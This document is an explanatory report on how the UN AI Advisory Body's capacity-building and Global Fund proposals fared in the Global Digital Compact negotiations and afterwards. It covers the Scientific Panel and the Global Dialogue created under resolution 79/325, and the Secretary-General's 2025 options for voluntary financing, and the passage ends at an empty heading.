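# What happened to the UN's AI capacity and fund proposals in the Global Digital Compact and after

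## What the Advisory Body proposed and what the Global Digital Compact kept

AI capacity-building is the United Nations' term for helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions it needs to use, adapt and govern artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of countries and companies hold most of these resources, and since 2023 UN officials and governments have debated how poorer countries could get more of them. Two documents from September 2024 are central to that debate. *Governing AI for Humanity* is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts from government, business, universities and civil society whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) sets out what the UN's member states intend to do together about digital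 technology.

The Advisory Body could only make recommendations. The Compact carries more weight because governments negotiated it and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024, as annex I to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. Guterres first proposed such a compact in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, an online record of the process. AI governance is the last of the Compact's five objectives, after closing digital divides, widening the digital economy, safety and rights online, and data governance.

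### Reading a General Assembly text

The General Assembly can use a resolution to direct the UN's own bodies, but a resolution is not a treaty and no court enforces it. The verb that opens a clause shows whether the Assembly has given such a direction. Where the Assembly "decides", the resolution itself settles the matter. In paragraph 74 of the Compact (as numbered in the text published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), for example, governments decide to hold a high-level review of the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Where the Assembly "requests" something of the Secretary-General, UN staff have an instruction, but only to do what the clause describes. "Encourages", "invites" and "calls on" introduce appeals, which the people addressed may ignore without breaching anything. The many sentences in the Compact that begin "we commit" or "we will" are political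 promises, and they tend to produce action only if a nearby clause identifies who has to act next.

A proposal can therefore survive in one sense and be missing in another. The same five steps distinguish these senses for every proposal discussed below.

1. Named: governments mention the proposal in a text they have agreed.
2. Mandated: a body with the authority to do so has instructed someone to create it.
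3. Set up: it exists, with members, staff or rules of its own.
4. Funded: it has money, or a donor's firm promise of money. A target does not count.
5. Working: countries are getting from it what its designers intended.

The order is usual but not necessary, because universities or UN agencies can set something up without waiting for the Assembly.

### The seven recommendations

Guterres launched the Advisory Body's report on 19 September 2024. In the launch message, which carries the headline *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* (United Nations), he went through all seven recommendations and gave them his full support. They were:

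1. an international scientific panel on AI, whose members would serve in a personal capacity and report on what AI can do and on its opportunities and risks;
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings and open to other parties as well as governments;
3. an AI standards exchange, in which standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and look for gaps;
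4. an AI capacity development network;
5. a global fund for AI;
6. a global AI data framework, with common definitions and principles for the data on which developers train AI models, including where the data come from;
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General and supporting the other six.

The capacity development network would link centres affiliated with the UN. The centres would train public officials to govern AI, and provide trainers, computing time and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs who wanted to use AI for local public purposes. A team in a country without large computers could adapt a model on a machine elsewhere, under agreed access rules. The Advisory Body also proposed test environments, online courses, and fellowships at universities and technology companies.

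Much of what the network handed out would have to come from the fund. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to have an independent governance structure and to take contributions in cash and in kind from public and private sources. A cloud company, for instance, could give processor time instead of money. The fund would pass these resources on, partly through the network, for shared computing, testing tools, data sets and a library of models useful for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. The stated aim was to put a floor under the AI divide, meaning a minimum for the countries that have least. There was no suggestion that they would catch up with the leaders.

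The Advisory Body also considered a much larger institution, an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It did not recommend one for the time being, but accepted that governments might need one if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. The absence of an agency from the Compact is therefore consistent with the Advisory Body's advice.

### The Compact's wording, recommendation by recommendation

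The table pairs each proposal with the closest passage in the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The last column gives the result of the five-step test as of the day of adoption.

| Advisory Body's proposal | Nearest wording in the Compact | Position on 22 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Paragraph 56(a): governments commit to establish "a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" | Named and mandated, with terms still to negotiate |
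| Policy dialogue | Paragraph 56(b): governments commit to initiate "a Global Dialogue on AI Governance" | Named and mandated, with terms still to negotiate |
| Standards exchange | Paragraph 58: "We call on standards development organizations to collaborate" | Not named; an appeal to outside bodies |
| Capacity development network | Paragraph 60: "We encourage the development of international partnerships" | Not named; an appeal |
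| Global fund | Paragraph 63: a request for "innovative voluntary financing options" | Named; the mandate covers a set of options only |
| Data framework | Data section: a request for "a dedicated working group" on data governance | Not named; a different process mandated |
| AI office | Paragraph 72: a request for a proposal for an office for "system-wide coordination" | Not named; a proposal for a broader office mandated |

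The panel and the dialogue did best, as much because of paragraph 57 as paragraph 56. In paragraph 57, governments asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two negotiators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out how both bodies would function. The promise therefore came with a next step and people responsible for it, and the Assembly completed the work in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

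In paragraph 63, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop "options", in the plural, so a single fund was one possible answer among several. The options had to be "voluntary", which ruled out any charge on the assessed dues that every member state owes the UN. They also had to complement existing UN funding mechanisms and "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI, so the Secretary-General had to consider the idea but could depart from it. He was to submit the options "for consideration" by the Assembly, which could then approve one, amend it or do nothing.

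The adopted Compact does not call on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund, although Euronews (2024) reported the day after adoption that it did. The closest passage is paragraph 67, which invites companies and philanthropists to consider financial pledges for implementing the Compact as a whole.

The UN's own tracking page for paragraph 63, *Objective 5.9* (United Nations), could be misread in a similar way because it marks the milestone "Completed". That status refers to the request for a report, which the Secretary-General fulfilled by submitting the United Nations financing report in July 2025. The fund itself had not advanced on the five-step test, since a report on options neither mandates a fund nor provides money for one.

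Of the remaining four proposals, the capacity development network and the standards exchange fared worst. The Compact doesn't name them or instruct anyone to create them. On capacity, governments encourage partnerships in paragraph 60 and promise in paragraph 61 to use existing UN and other mechanisms, but neither paragraph mentions linked centres. Paragraph 58 leaves it to standards organisations to cooperate towards AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights", and does not provide for a register, secretariat or meeting place.

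The data framework has a partial substitute. Governments asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that advises on technology policy, to form a working group on data governance, and encouraged it to report by the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The group may propose principles, ways to make national data systems compatible, and arrangements for sharing the benefits of data. But its subject is data governance "as relevant for development", which is much broader than AI training data, and the request does not require it to address where training data comes from, which was central to the Advisory Body's proposal.

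The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which opened on 1 January 2025, is related to the AI office the Advisory Body proposed but has a different role. The Advisory Body wanted staff dedicated to AI who would support a panel, a network and a fund. Paragraph 72 called for an office that would absorb the existing Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology and coordinate digital work across the UN system, but it did not instruct that office to run any of the three. Some of the AI office's intended work has still gone to ODET, which the tracking page lists as the lead entity for paragraph 63.

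### How the fund left the drafts and partly returned

Only the final text of the Compact has any standing, but the drafts show which ideas governments removed. Ambassadors Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They circulated the first full text, known as the zero draft, with a letter that the United Nations (2024) distributed on 1 April 2024.

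The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) asked the Secretary-General to set up, on his own authority, a "Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development" (paragraph 50). The fund would support data sets, computing capacity for running existing models on local data, training courses, and AI applications for the SDGs. Paragraph 51 set a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions at launch in 2025. No donor had committed the money, and the same paragraph called for the Secretary-General to open talks with potential donors. The fund also differed somewhat from the one the Advisory Body later described, because the Secretary-General would have controlled it, while the Advisory Body wanted independent governance.

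The co-facilitators issued revision 1 on 15 May, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). The text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) keeps the fund and the $100 million, but changes "target amount" to "initial amount". In a smaller change, revision 1 no longer listed the UN Digital Cooperation Fund, a pooled fund launched in 2023, among the places where donors could pool money for the Compact, as the zero draft had.

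Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, dropped the sum and the launch date. It kept the instruction to establish a fund, under the shorter name "Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development", along with a requirement that the Secretary-General report progress within 12 months. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) described the new draft as lighter in some places and stronger in others, and the loss of the sum and date made the fund provision lighter.

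Fifteen days later, the text no longer included a fund. Paragraph 62 of the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider, and the encouragement to invest now singled out private companies and philanthropy.

General interest in AI capacity-building continued during those two weeks. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", which China had sponsored. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) describes this resolution and resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI, as the UN's first two truly global efforts in this field. Resolution 78/311 did not create a fund either. Governments evidently agreed that poorer countries needed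 help with AI well before they could agree on an institution to pay for it.

The co-facilitators put revision 3 through a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless a delegation objects by a deadline. Global Radar's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the European Union, the G77 (a bloc of more than 130 developing countries), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that objected on 16 July, but does not link any of them to a clause. Outsiders could not see the disagreements because revision 3, unlike earlier versions, was not public at the time, as a coalition of civil society groups complained in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). By then only member states were in the room, according to DNS Research Federation's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024).

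Revision 4 followed on 27 August, with a new silence deadline two days later. In a post to a mailing list for internet governance specialists, Alexander (2024) noted that the AI panel, the yearly dialogue and the proposed UN office were all still in the text. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, a critique of the draft at this stage, objected to "innovative financing options" that relied on private companies and philanthropy, which suggests that the July approach to funding was also still in place. More redrafting followed. On 15 September, Gatto (2024) shared a comparison of six versions on the same list, one more than the zero draft and four revisions.

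Between July and adoption, the fund proposal was partly restored. "Invite" became "request", which made the call for a report an instruction to the Secretary-General. The paragraph again named the Advisory Body's Global Fund, as something to take into account. It also became more cautious about what the report might propose, adding the qualifier "voluntary" and a duty to complement existing mechanisms.

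The other AI provisions also changed, though less sharply. In the zero draft, the scientific panel was to issue reports every six months and give early warning where necessary. Revision 2 called for annual reports, and the final text sets no timetable. The dialogue began as a yearly meeting that included experts from government AI safety institutes. Revision 1 turned it into a "contact group" of government specialists, and the final text made it a forum for governments and all other interested parties. On capacity-building, the April draft included a commitment to increase it, which the May draft replaced with encouragement of partnerships. Revision 2 added that these partnerships were to widen access to open models, training data and computing power, and the final text kept that wording.

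### Who wanted the fund out

The public record does not show which governments asked for the fund's removal. The best evidence of early positions is a machine-generated transcript of the co-facilitators' meeting of 5 April, Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Its exact wording is not reliable. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, called the draft's AI proposals a good basis, but wanted new bodies only where they filled a gap or strengthened existing arrangements, and pointed to the UN's shortage of cash. The United States asked delegations to support existing UN entities and avoid duplication, and wanted rigorous analysis behind any recommendation on AI governance. Romania named the fund as something to examine, and thought new structures mattered less than good policy.

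None of these speakers asked for the fund to be deleted. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, speaking for French-speaking countries, proposed an additional voluntary fund against digital illiteracy. The foundation ICT4Peace (2024) was unconvinced by the fund and the draft's other new mechanisms, and asked for a full discussion of the reasons for each.

The July deletion of the fund cannot be confidently attributed to American caution about duplication or the G77's remarks about cash. The April statements came three months earlier, too early to explain a specific edit, and the countries that broke silence on 16 July did so after the fund had already been deleted. Their objections could just as well have helped to bring its name back.

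### What the timing explains

The Advisory Body published its final report three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. Since April, negotiators had worked from the experts' interim report of December 2023 and from what they knew of the group's continuing discussions. The interim report described the functions that international AI governance should perform but left most questions about institutions open. At the meeting of 5 April, Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, asked for flexibility in the AI section because the final recommendations were still months away. The reference to a Global Fund in paragraph 63 is very unlikely to have come from delegates reading a final report published so soon before adoption. Their own drafts had included a fund from April until revision 3 dropped it in July.

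The gaps in the table therefore do not all mean the same thing. None of the drafts from April to July includes a capacity development network or a standards exchange, so there is no sign that governments considered either proposal and rejected it. The AI office is a similar case. From the zero draft onwards, delegates discussed an office for digital technology in general and argued about how firmly to promise it. Revision 2 included a commitment to establish the office, but revision 3 included only a request for a proposal.

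Governments retreated more clearly on data governance. Under revision 1, they would have begun talks on an international framework during the 2024–25 session, aiming for consensus by 2030. Revision 2 delayed the start, and revision 3 replaced the talks with the working group. Governments retreated even further on the fund. They were considering a named institution, an instruction to create it and, until June, a sum of money, but the text they adopted kept only the name.

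## What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can do about AI capacity

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the bodies the Advisory Body had proposed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out their rules and passed without a vote. UN officials present both bodies as a response to unequal AI capacity. How much they can do about it depends on the powers and money the Assembly gave them.

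### What the Assembly created

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and do not carry out their own studies. The Panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter thematic briefs. It could therefore report that a lack of local data holds back medical AI in poorer countries, but it could not direct anyone to pay for that data. Military uses of AI are outside the remit of both the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

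The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days, held alongside a larger UN event in Geneva or New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary, so delegations do not negotiate a closing text.

Both bodies resemble what the Advisory Body had asked for, although it wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year. More significantly, the Assembly left out the network, the fund and the AI office that were to work alongside them, so Resolution 79/325 covers only the parts of the Advisory Body's plan that produce reports and discussion.

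### The clauses on capacity and money

Paragraph 4(b) makes capacity gaps one of seven subjects for the Global Dialogue. Delegates are to discuss access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, "with a view to leveraging existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". The word "existing" steers the discussion away from new institutions but does not prevent delegates from proposing one.

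The Assembly "stresses" in paragraph 9 that the work of both bodies will help to inform and improve capacity-building. It then "encourages" but does not instruct UN agencies to take that work into account, within their current mandates and resources.

In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", which means without a new budget. In paragraph 11, it encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make public, voluntary contributions. These are for running the Panel and the Dialogue, including travel for participants from developing countries, but not for computers, data or training in those countries. For the first Dialogue, the UN's *FAQ* lists four contributors of travel support: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll) and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

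Resolution 79/325 neither creates a fund for AI capacity nor provides a mandate for one. It also does not mention the Secretary-General's financing report, submitted eight weeks earlier, on 2 July 2025. This omission is only weak evidence that governments had rejected the report's ideas, because the Compact had assigned the two new bodies and the financing options to separate processes.

### What changed between the drafts

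Negotiators issued a zero draft in March 2025 and four revisions between May and July, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The table tracks the main provisions of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* from revision 2 through revisions 3 and 4 to the adopted text.

| Provision | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
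|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity as a subject | "Capacity gaps", with no detail | Adds applications, computing skills and existing mechanisms | As revision 3 | As revision 3 |
| Role in capacity-building | None stated | Assembly "decides" that both bodies' work "shall contribute" | Assembly "stresses" and "encourages" | As revision 4 |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
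| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Military AI | No explicit exclusion | Outside the resolution | Also outside both bodies' activities | As revision 4 |
| AI text for the 2027 review | A chapter within the review | A separate resolution beforehand | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

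Revision 3, in June, strengthened the text on capacity-building and would have required the Panel and the Dialogue to work with UN agencies on it. Revision 4, in July, weakened this requirement to an expectation and left the agencies free to decide what to do with the results. The drafts do not record which governments wanted the change. All three revisions offered the same funding as the final text, from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

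The limit on nationality affected who sits on the Panel. Revision 4 would have allowed any number of members from one country, as long as no more than two shared an affiliation. Under the final rule, the United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

### The appointment vote and the American objection

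More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward for the Panel's 40 places. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the experts on the Secretary-General's list (South Centre, 2026) by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the initiative but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote.

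The United States had asked for the vote. It called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although less than six months earlier it had not forced a vote on the resolution creating the Panel. Spain, which had co-facilitated the negotiations on that resolution, replied that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, wanted international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. In its own statement, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

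These replies defend international governance, which the United States did not want the UN to take on. A more direct answer is that the Panel does not govern. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and under resolution 79/325 its reports are not binding. Still, science and politics are hard to separate here. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*, a critique with different concerns from Washington's, argues that questions such as how states should build computing capacity and attract private investment are "fundamentally political". The charge of overreach looks weak as a claim about the Panel's formal powers, but somewhat stronger as a challenge to the idea that its choice of questions can be neutral.

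### What the Panel has found about unequal capacity

The Panel briefed the Assembly in June 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10% (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

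The Panel's main argument is that access to AI is not the same as capacity. It divides capacity into infrastructure, talent, and governments' ability to understand and regulate AI. A country that rents foreign models and cloud services has access, but may lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". For example, models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so the same product can be less safe in a poorer country.

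Access also does little where other services are missing. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and patients benefited because an existing care network followed up the results. The Panel lists measures that could build capacity, including joint doctoral programmes, computing credits and national AI safety institutes. It also says that financing from many parties, including the proposed Global Fund for AI, "may help". This endorses the fund only mildly, and the Panel does not say how large it should be or who should pay.

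The Panel's mandate limits it to synthesising existing research, and the Panel itself says that research on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Its findings are therefore weakest for the countries with the greatest needs, where there is the least evidence.

The Panel returned to the subject in its second thematic brief, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists under 20 November 2026. The brief says a country can gain capacity by using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building its own. All three routes require data, suitable computing power, skills and working institutions. The Panel added that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing and carefully selected local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*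 (2026). In keeping with its mandate, the Panel recommended no single route and left each country to choose according to its needs and priorities.

The Panel judged that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any layer, because many projects can draw on the same data set, yet attract the least investment. This is its most useful finding for donors because, if the Panel is right, a programme that paid only for processors would miss the scarcest input. Test sets written with native speakers are an inexpensive example of what is lacking. They let a government check how well a system works in its country's languages before buying it.

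CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Even the annual reports are produced quickly compared with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which take six to seven years. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026), and will be a better test of these findings.

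### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN. This turnout matters because most countries had been absent from earlier talks. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Judging by these totals, more than 80 of those 118 probably sent delegations to Geneva.

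One of the four discussion groups dealt with capacity. Its opening speakers made much the same distinction as the Panel, according to the machine-generated transcript in the UN's *Bridging AI divides*. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme warned that institutions could not keep pace with the AI reaching countries through procurement and vendors. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said his government had given out over 1.2 million laptops and tablets, but pupils in mountainous areas with poor connections used them to play solitaire.

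UN agencies also presented a survey of their own work. In a separate resolution, on the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the General Assembly had told them to map AI capacity-building and report to the Dialogue. They found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to another machine-generated transcript, the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of these, about one in seven, involved more than one entity. Tools and research products dominated the list, while training was comparatively scarce.

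Several participants wanted the Dialogue to do more about funding. CCG (2026), a research centre in Delhi, had asked the meeting in a written submission to advance the Global Fund proposal. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for wider access to financing for AI infrastructure in developing countries. Guterres also pressed for the fund in Geneva.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. Its conclusions on capacity are in four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The second area describes persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and calls "sustained investment" essential. It gives no sum, donor or deadline, and none of the four areas mentions the fund. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance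 Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also reports calls for greater investment, but no commitment to provide it. The co-chairs' summary records their own observations, so it does not bind any government.

### Whether the two bodies advance capacity

There is a reasonable case that the Panel and the Dialogue add to AI capacity. Knowledge is part of capacity, and a ministry with no AI specialists can now consult the Panel's independent assessment, which it could not have produced itself. The Dialogue gives governments outside the main AI groupings a regular place to state what they need. The agencies' survey could also help countries find existing support through an online directory called the UN AI Resource Hub.

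Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can tell 66 UN entities to merge overlapping programmes, and neither has money to fill the gaps it finds. The Panel's own analysis also shows how little information can achieve alone, since it traces the benefits of AI to investment in data, skills and institutions. At best, the two bodies can influence those who control budgets. That is harder because the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power in the Panel's figures, does not accept the Panel's role.

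Both bodies are working on the five-step test, but as sources of evidence and places for discussion. Their success does not move the fund, or any other way of paying for AI capacity, up a step.

### The decisions due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. The Panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

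Unlike their predecessors, the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments under paragraph 8 to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. Agreement may be difficult. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Financing for capacity could become one of the common understandings, but paragraph 8 does not require governments to discuss it.

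The results will go to the high-level review of the Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider at that review whether the terms of both bodies should continue. Revision 2 had said that it "shall" review them. The resolution sets no expiry date, so a review that ended without a decision would not by itself close either body. The present Panel members' terms run until February 2029.

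The review also gives governments a chance to create the fund. The General Assembly is responsible for the review and can instruct the Secretary-General to set up the fund if enough governments want it.

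## How the proposed Global Fund for AI would work

Governments that wanted to create the fund in 2027 could start from the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the financing report that the Compact had requested. It covers what a fund would pay for, who would run it and where the money might come from, though these are all still only suggestions.

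### Five tiers and a floor

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, based on their computing power, data, skills, national strategy, international cooperation and digital economy. The kind of funding that suits a country depends on its tier.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Suitable money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few specialists, little usable data, usually no AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
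| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries; trials in health, education or farming | As tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or similar, some start-ups, a strategy in operation | Development banks, patient investors, public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable energy, a skilled workforce | As tier 2 |
| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models of its own | Private shares and debt |

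The tiers have no numerical thresholds, and the financing report does not assign any country to a tier. Guterres expects tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of least developed, landlocked and small island countries. Together, these three UN categories contain 92 member states, which the report calls vulnerable.

Private investors mostly stay away from tiers 0 and 1 because the likely return is too low for the risk. A company that built a data centre in a tier 0 country, for example, might have to pay for its own backup power, recruit from a handful of specialists and sell to customers with little money. Lenders hold back for the same reason, so countries that lack infrastructure struggle to borrow money to build it.

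Guterres proposes to start these countries off with a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This means a country has enough skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation, to begin developing AI. A health ministry at this level could adapt an existing model to local needs and try it in a few clinics, but it could not train a large model from scratch. Officials would also know enough to write sensible rules and take part in international talks. Guterres expects the minimum to be similar in size in most countries at first, but the financing report gives no cost for it.

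An Oxford white paper, *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), independently supports matching finance to a country's stage of development. It also suggests why a minimum is a more realistic aim than catching up. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen, while the amount used to train the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. However, the white paper applies its stages separately to computing, data and algorithms. A country with good data and hardly any computing power would not fit clearly into a single tier, which would matter if its tier decided whether it could apply for money.

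### The evidence of a gap

In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84%. UN staff took these figures from a Stanford University index. They are only a rough guide to capacity because, as the UN Secretary-General acknowledges, many countries that have a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

As further evidence, the report cites AI funding, most of which has a national or regional purpose. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten of the least developed countries, might still miss out on the funds announced so far.

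The count of 48 draws on an overview of financing announcements from 2020 to 2025, one of five reference papers on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page. The real gap could be larger, because several announcements had no clear source of funds, or smaller, because an ordinary aid project can help a country without appearing in any global announcement.

### The fund, the platform and the matching service

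The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the $100 million in the Compact's first draft. Guterres calls this an "initial commitment", but the financing report names no donor who had committed any of it. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* more accurately calls it an "initial target". The money is meant to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and help some reach tier 2.

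If the fund were divided equally among all 92 vulnerable states, each would get about $11 million to $33 million, or roughly $3 million to $8 million a year over four years. The fund would begin with a smaller group, whose size Guterres leaves open. If that group had 30 countries, the average would be $33 million to $100 million. The report gives no price for the minimum capacity, so readers can't tell from it whether these sums would be enough.

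A government would apply with a proposal that set out its goals, activities and budget. Independent technical panels would assess it, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other parties, including representatives of the recipients, would guide the decisions. An administrative agent would manage the money. Smaller donors and civil society groups could comment through an advisory group, which commercial interests were not supposed to dominate. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals.

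The technical panels would provide some of the independence the Advisory Body wanted, but donors would still help decide where the money goes. The report does not specify how many seats recipients would get.

Guterres considers both conventional grants, which give a poor country predictable income, and grants that depend on results. His model for the second kind is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Countries design and run its programmes, independent experts review their proposals, and further payments depend on meeting agreed targets.

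Results are easier to count in health. Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023) credits the health fund with 230 million mosquito nets and HIV treatment for 3.3 million people in its first ten years. AI capacity has no comparable unit. If grants depended on publishing a strategy, a government could qualify and still have no one able to carry it out. If they depended on a working application, a tier 0 country might need the money to build one before it could qualify. The AI fund could avoid much of this problem by paying for basic equipment and training in advance and linking only later grants to results.

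The second part of the proposal is a coordination platform for funders, who would keep control of their own budgets. Major donors would meet every quarter to compare plans. They could also agree on common measures of success and share lists of projects ready for investment. The platform would serve countries in every tier, whether or not the fund existed.

The third part is a service that would match countries with help in kind, such as computing credits, training and data sets. Companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent, but a country could become dependent on the first company that helped it. As a safeguard, Guterres says help should come at the recipient's request and fit its national AI strategy. Most of the least developed countries would need help writing a strategy before this safeguard could protect them.

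### Where the money could come from

Grants from governments and foundations would be the fund's main income. Development banks could lend alongside it, and there is some evidence that a small pool of grants can lead to much larger loans. GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* reports that a World Bank partnership on digital development, created in 2017, raised $50 million from donors and helped bring about more than $10 billion in lending and investment. But countries have to repay loans, and Guterres expects development finance to become easier to obtain only as countries leave tier 0. Lending would therefore do least for the countries the fund is mainly meant to help.

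AI development bonds would make money available sooner. They would copy the vaccine bonds that finance Gavi, an alliance that pays for immunisation in poorer countries. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges that last 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years by bringing forward money that governments had already promised, so an AI version would need similar promises first.

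In a debt swap, a creditor would cancel some of a country's debt, and the country would spend an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This could help a government that was keeping up its repayments, but one that had stopped paying would save no cash from the cancellation and would have to find the AI money elsewhere.

The most unusual source is a consortium of large technology companies that would voluntarily donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Guterres also suggests small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges and other blockchain services, but does not propose a rate.

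The technology contribution would raise $1 billion from $2 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or from $10 trillion at 0.01%. A company with $100 billion of qualifying sales a year would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, so twenty companies of that size would raise between $200 million and $1 billion a year. These figures are illustrations, because Guterres does not define which transactions would count.

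The cost to each company would be small, so the main uncertainty is whether enough companies would agree. UN staff consulted potential contributors, a process covered in one of the reference papers, but the financing report does not identify a company that offered to take part.

### Taxes and donations

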